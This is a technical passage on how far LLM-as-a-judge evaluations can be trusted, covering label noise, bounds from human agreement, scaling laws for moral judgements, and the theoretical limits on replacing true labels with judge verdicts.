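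Judges' measured errors do cluster in this way. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports results separately for "nearly agree" and "ambiguous" items. With the basic prompt, judges scored 98.1% on the nearly agree items and 61.8% on the ambiguous ones, where they made 359 of their 406 errors. Judges can also rank differently on the two groups. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 99.2% to 94.4% on the nearly agree items but lost by 60.3% to 70.2% on the ambiguous ones. The comparison on ambiguous items rests on only about 140 items. A low score on ambiguous items may be due to faults in the labels or in the judges.

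### Noisy labels or a judge that has stopped improving

One check is whether any other judge scores higher on the same labels, because random noise limits every judge equally. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* makes this possible for Qwen3 on four datasets:

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
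| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (200 technical questions) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons between responses, Qwen3 was no more accurate with almost 19 times as many parameters. Noise in the labels can't be the whole reason, since another model scored about 8 points higher on them. Only one step between model sizes, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, brought a statistically robust gain, and it did so only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

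The same check applies to the Qwen3.5 plateau. Cao and colleagues raised the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.8% to 75.7% on the same test labels by fine-tuning it, so random label errors can't have capped the prompted judges at about 71%. The fine-tuned score also implies that at most about 24% of the labels are randomly wrong. The prompted model's true accuracy is still very uncertain. By the formula, it would be 76% if 10% of the labels were wrong and 90% if 24% were.

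A more direct method is to recheck some of the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) did this for the task of detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. Each label was based on two sources of evidence. One listener rechecked 197 clips and found the labels 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed, 93.5% where they disagreed, and 97.1% overall. The best model scored 86.1%, so label noise was not what limited its score. Three of the 197 rechecks were themselves wrong.

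Collecting more votes on each pair also separates the two explanations. If individual voters are wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other, the majority of three is wrong only 10.4% of the time. The measured score of a judge with a true accuracy of 90% would then rise from 74% to about 82%. If the labels were already correct and the judge scored 74%, the extra votes would not change its score.

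Adding more votes removes individual errors but not a preference that most voters share, such as one for a particular style. Li and colleagues found that the average scores of their 12 human raters and of their six models were each highly reliable, but that the two averages agreed less well with each other. Random error by individual raters can't explain much of the disagreement between them.

### Human agreement as a limit

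When nobody knows the right answer, agreement between people offers an estimate of the noise. If two raters each choose wrongly with probability $e$, independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{highest expected score} = 1-e = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

A judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. If two raters are each independently wrong on 20% of pairs, they agree on 68% of them, but a perfect judge would match either rater on 80%.

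Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, measured agreement on an especially difficult kind of preference, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark itself keeps 92 comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The last column applies the formula above to the agreement rates:

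| Labels | Agreement with other researchers | Implied highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 87% |

The implied limits are rough because the formula treats both raters as equally reliable. Here, the confident researchers' labels were compared with those of colleagues with any level of confidence, so the real limit for the filtered labels is probably higher.

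The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% on the filtered labels, and the worst scored 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs usually scores between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance. A better judge could score much higher on these labels, but on the unfiltered labels even a perfect judge would have scored little more than 60%.

Recordings of the discussions show that the "noise" has several causes. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Careful relabelling can fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would turn out, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. In those cases neither researcher is necessarily wrong, so a judge can only predict which view a particular researcher holds.

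Other datasets differ widely in how much room they leave for judges to improve. On PandaLM, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a kappa of 0.920 between people and 0.753 for the best judge. On the technical questions it uses from Judge's Verdict, the best judge reached 0.620 and people reached 0.562. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether chatbots give way to manipulative arguments, reports kappas of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. It attributes most of the error to ambiguous labels, but the human comparison covers only 30 items.

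### A power law for moral choices

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) fits a curve to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The models chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. This task resembles preference judgement because it has no answer key, though it is not text evaluation.

Up to 10,000 scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' ages, their number and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor influenced a model's choices, which gives a profile of nine numbers, and compared it with the average human profile from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. If $m_k$ and $h_k$ are the model's and people's values for factor $k$, the distance between them is

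$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Across the models, this distance fell with size $S$ as

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Increasing the parameter count tenfold therefore multiplies the distance by $10^{-0.10} = 0.79$, a cut of about 21%. Doubling the parameter count cuts the distance by about 7%, and halving the distance takes roughly 1,000 times as many parameters. Random label noise is unlikely to explain such slow progress, because the human profile averages 40 million decisions.

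The trend is clear, but individual models can lie far from it. Size explains half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance ($R^2 = 0.50$). Even after model family is accounted for, the scatter has a standard deviation of about 0.095 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so a typical model lies about 20% below the curve or 24% above it. This scatter is about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size. If it follows a normal distribution, a model ten times larger than another will be closer to human preferences only about 77% of the time. Takemoto notes that the scatter is smaller among large models, which makes forecasts for them somewhat more reliable.

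The shape of the curve is also uncertain. A logarithmic curve, on which every tenfold increase in model size reduces the distance by the same amount, had an $R^2$ of 0.47. This isn't strictly comparable with the power law's $R^2$, because one describes the distance and the other its logarithm, but the data don't appear to rule out either shape. The two curves' forecasts diverge beyond the largest model, since the logarithmic curve eventually reaches zero distance and the power law never does.

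Reasoning also reduces the effect of size. In Takemoto's fullest statistical model, a tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by 24% for ordinary models and by about 14% for those that reason at length. In the same fit, the distance is about 20% smaller for reasoning models at 10 billion parameters, but only 9% smaller at 100 billion. A curve fitted to small models without reasoning would therefore overstate how much size improves models that reason.

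### Mixing families and parameter counts

In a fit that combines several developers' models, the effects of better training may look like effects of size. If the developers with the largest models also have the best data, the curve will be too steep, and moving to a larger model in the same family will improve accuracy less than the curve predicts. Takemoto tested this by letting the line differ between DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and a mixed group of other models. The average slope barely changed, at −0.096.

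That supports a general effect of size but is weak evidence about any one family. Each group had only 8 to 19 models, and the estimated correlation between the groups' starting levels and slopes was exactly −1, which usually means there is too little data to estimate both. Adding release dates didn't improve the fit, but 95% of the models were released in 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to detect the effect of better training.

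Using total instead of active parameters can change a forecast more than a tenfold difference in size does. For Llama-4-Maverick, the power law predicts a distance 27% smaller with the model's 402 billion total parameters than with its 17 billion active parameters. Takemoto's fit uses only one size for each model, so it can't show which count matters.

If mixture-of-experts models judge like much smaller dense ones, plotting them by total parameters makes accuracy seem to stop improving at the largest sizes. The Qwen3.5 plateau disappears when active parameters are used instead. Fitting only dense models avoids the problem, but few families have dense models at the largest sizes. The alternative is to include both counts as separate terms. This requires pairs of models that differ only in total parameters, such as the two Llama 4 models.

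### When the judge is no better than the model it judges

Even a correct forecast of accuracy doesn't settle how useful a larger judge will be. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered someone who wants to know a new model's average score. True labels are expensive and the judge's verdicts are cheap but biased. The standard remedy is to collect both kinds for a small sample of $n$ answers, measure the judge's bias there, and correct the judge's average over a much larger sample of $N$:

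$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $s$ is the true score of an answer, 1 or 0, and $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's score. The result is right on average, but the correction is estimated from a small sample. With unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best weighting of verdicts and true labels, a given precision still requires a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the true labels needed without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's.

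Dorner and colleagues proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Correcting the judge's bias can then reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

To see why, take a model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge that assesses 85% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones correctly. The judge rejects 85 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 135 right ones. Most of its rejections are false alarms, and finding out how many takes nearly as many true labels as measuring the model's error rate directly. Dorner and colleagues' formulas give these results for judges of different accuracy:

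| Judge's accuracy | Model's score according to the judge | Rejected answers that are really wrong | True labels needed to match the precision of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 78% | 39% | 743 |
| 90% | 82% | 50% | 610 |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 395 |
| 98% | 88% | 84% | 191 |

The 90% judge is exactly as accurate as the model. It would do slightly better if its only errors were rejections of right answers, so that it rejected the 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The evaluation would then need 556 true labels. As the model's score approaches 100%, the number of labels needed in this best case falls towards 500, the limit in the theorem.

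A fixed judge therefore becomes less useful as the models it evaluates improve, and switching to a larger judge may only offset this decline. By the same formulas, a judge with 90% accuracy cuts the 1,000 labels to about 400 for a model that scores 70%, but only to about 750 for a model that scores 95%.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible saving was usually well below half. It exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Uncorrected judgements can also distort rankings, because a model loses a mark when it gets a question right and the judge gets it wrong. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the MMLU questions correctly, but when Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key, the order of ten leading models changed substantially.

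The theorem concerns a model's average score, not the reliability of single verdicts, and it assumes that true labels come from a random sample. It also doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be more accurate than the model without being better at the task. Larger judges can help most on such tasks. The theorem also covers human evaluators, so crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they assess are of little value.

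### Gains across model generations

Despite these limits, models can still improve quickly from one generation to the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models choose experiments. On each of eight AI research problems, the model decided what to try next and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on a single processor for up to 40 hours. The score measured how well the resulting system performed on hidden test data, so disagreement between human raters did not limit it.

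The main measure is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.30, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the ratio has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The apparent rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5 finished at 1.11 and 1.14 times the expert's score, but their ratios for computing time were 1.29 and 2.30.

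Neither trend shows the effect of parameter count alone, because the leading models' sizes are undisclosed and their training also changes between releases. Scores also vary with reasoning effort. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.01 and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 scored 0.45, but they also come from different developers and are about two years apart.

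The speed of progress also doesn't carry over to judging by human preference. Baig and colleagues' benchmark also covers research judgement, and nearly all the models they tested, released between October 2025 and August 2026, performed close to chance. Choosing between written proposals is a different task from running a series of experiments and learning from each result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems, the computing-time ratio fell by about half for each of the two models they tested, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems.

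Jaffe and Sherburn also made a forecast, and they separately measured the lowest error a model could reach. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before being given the results. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608, measured relative to the usual change between experiments. Repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each showed that random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.211. The best models had closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, and the fitted curve reaches 90% in October 2030, with a range from October 2029 to December 2031. The curve is based on release dates, so it does not predict how large those models would have to be.
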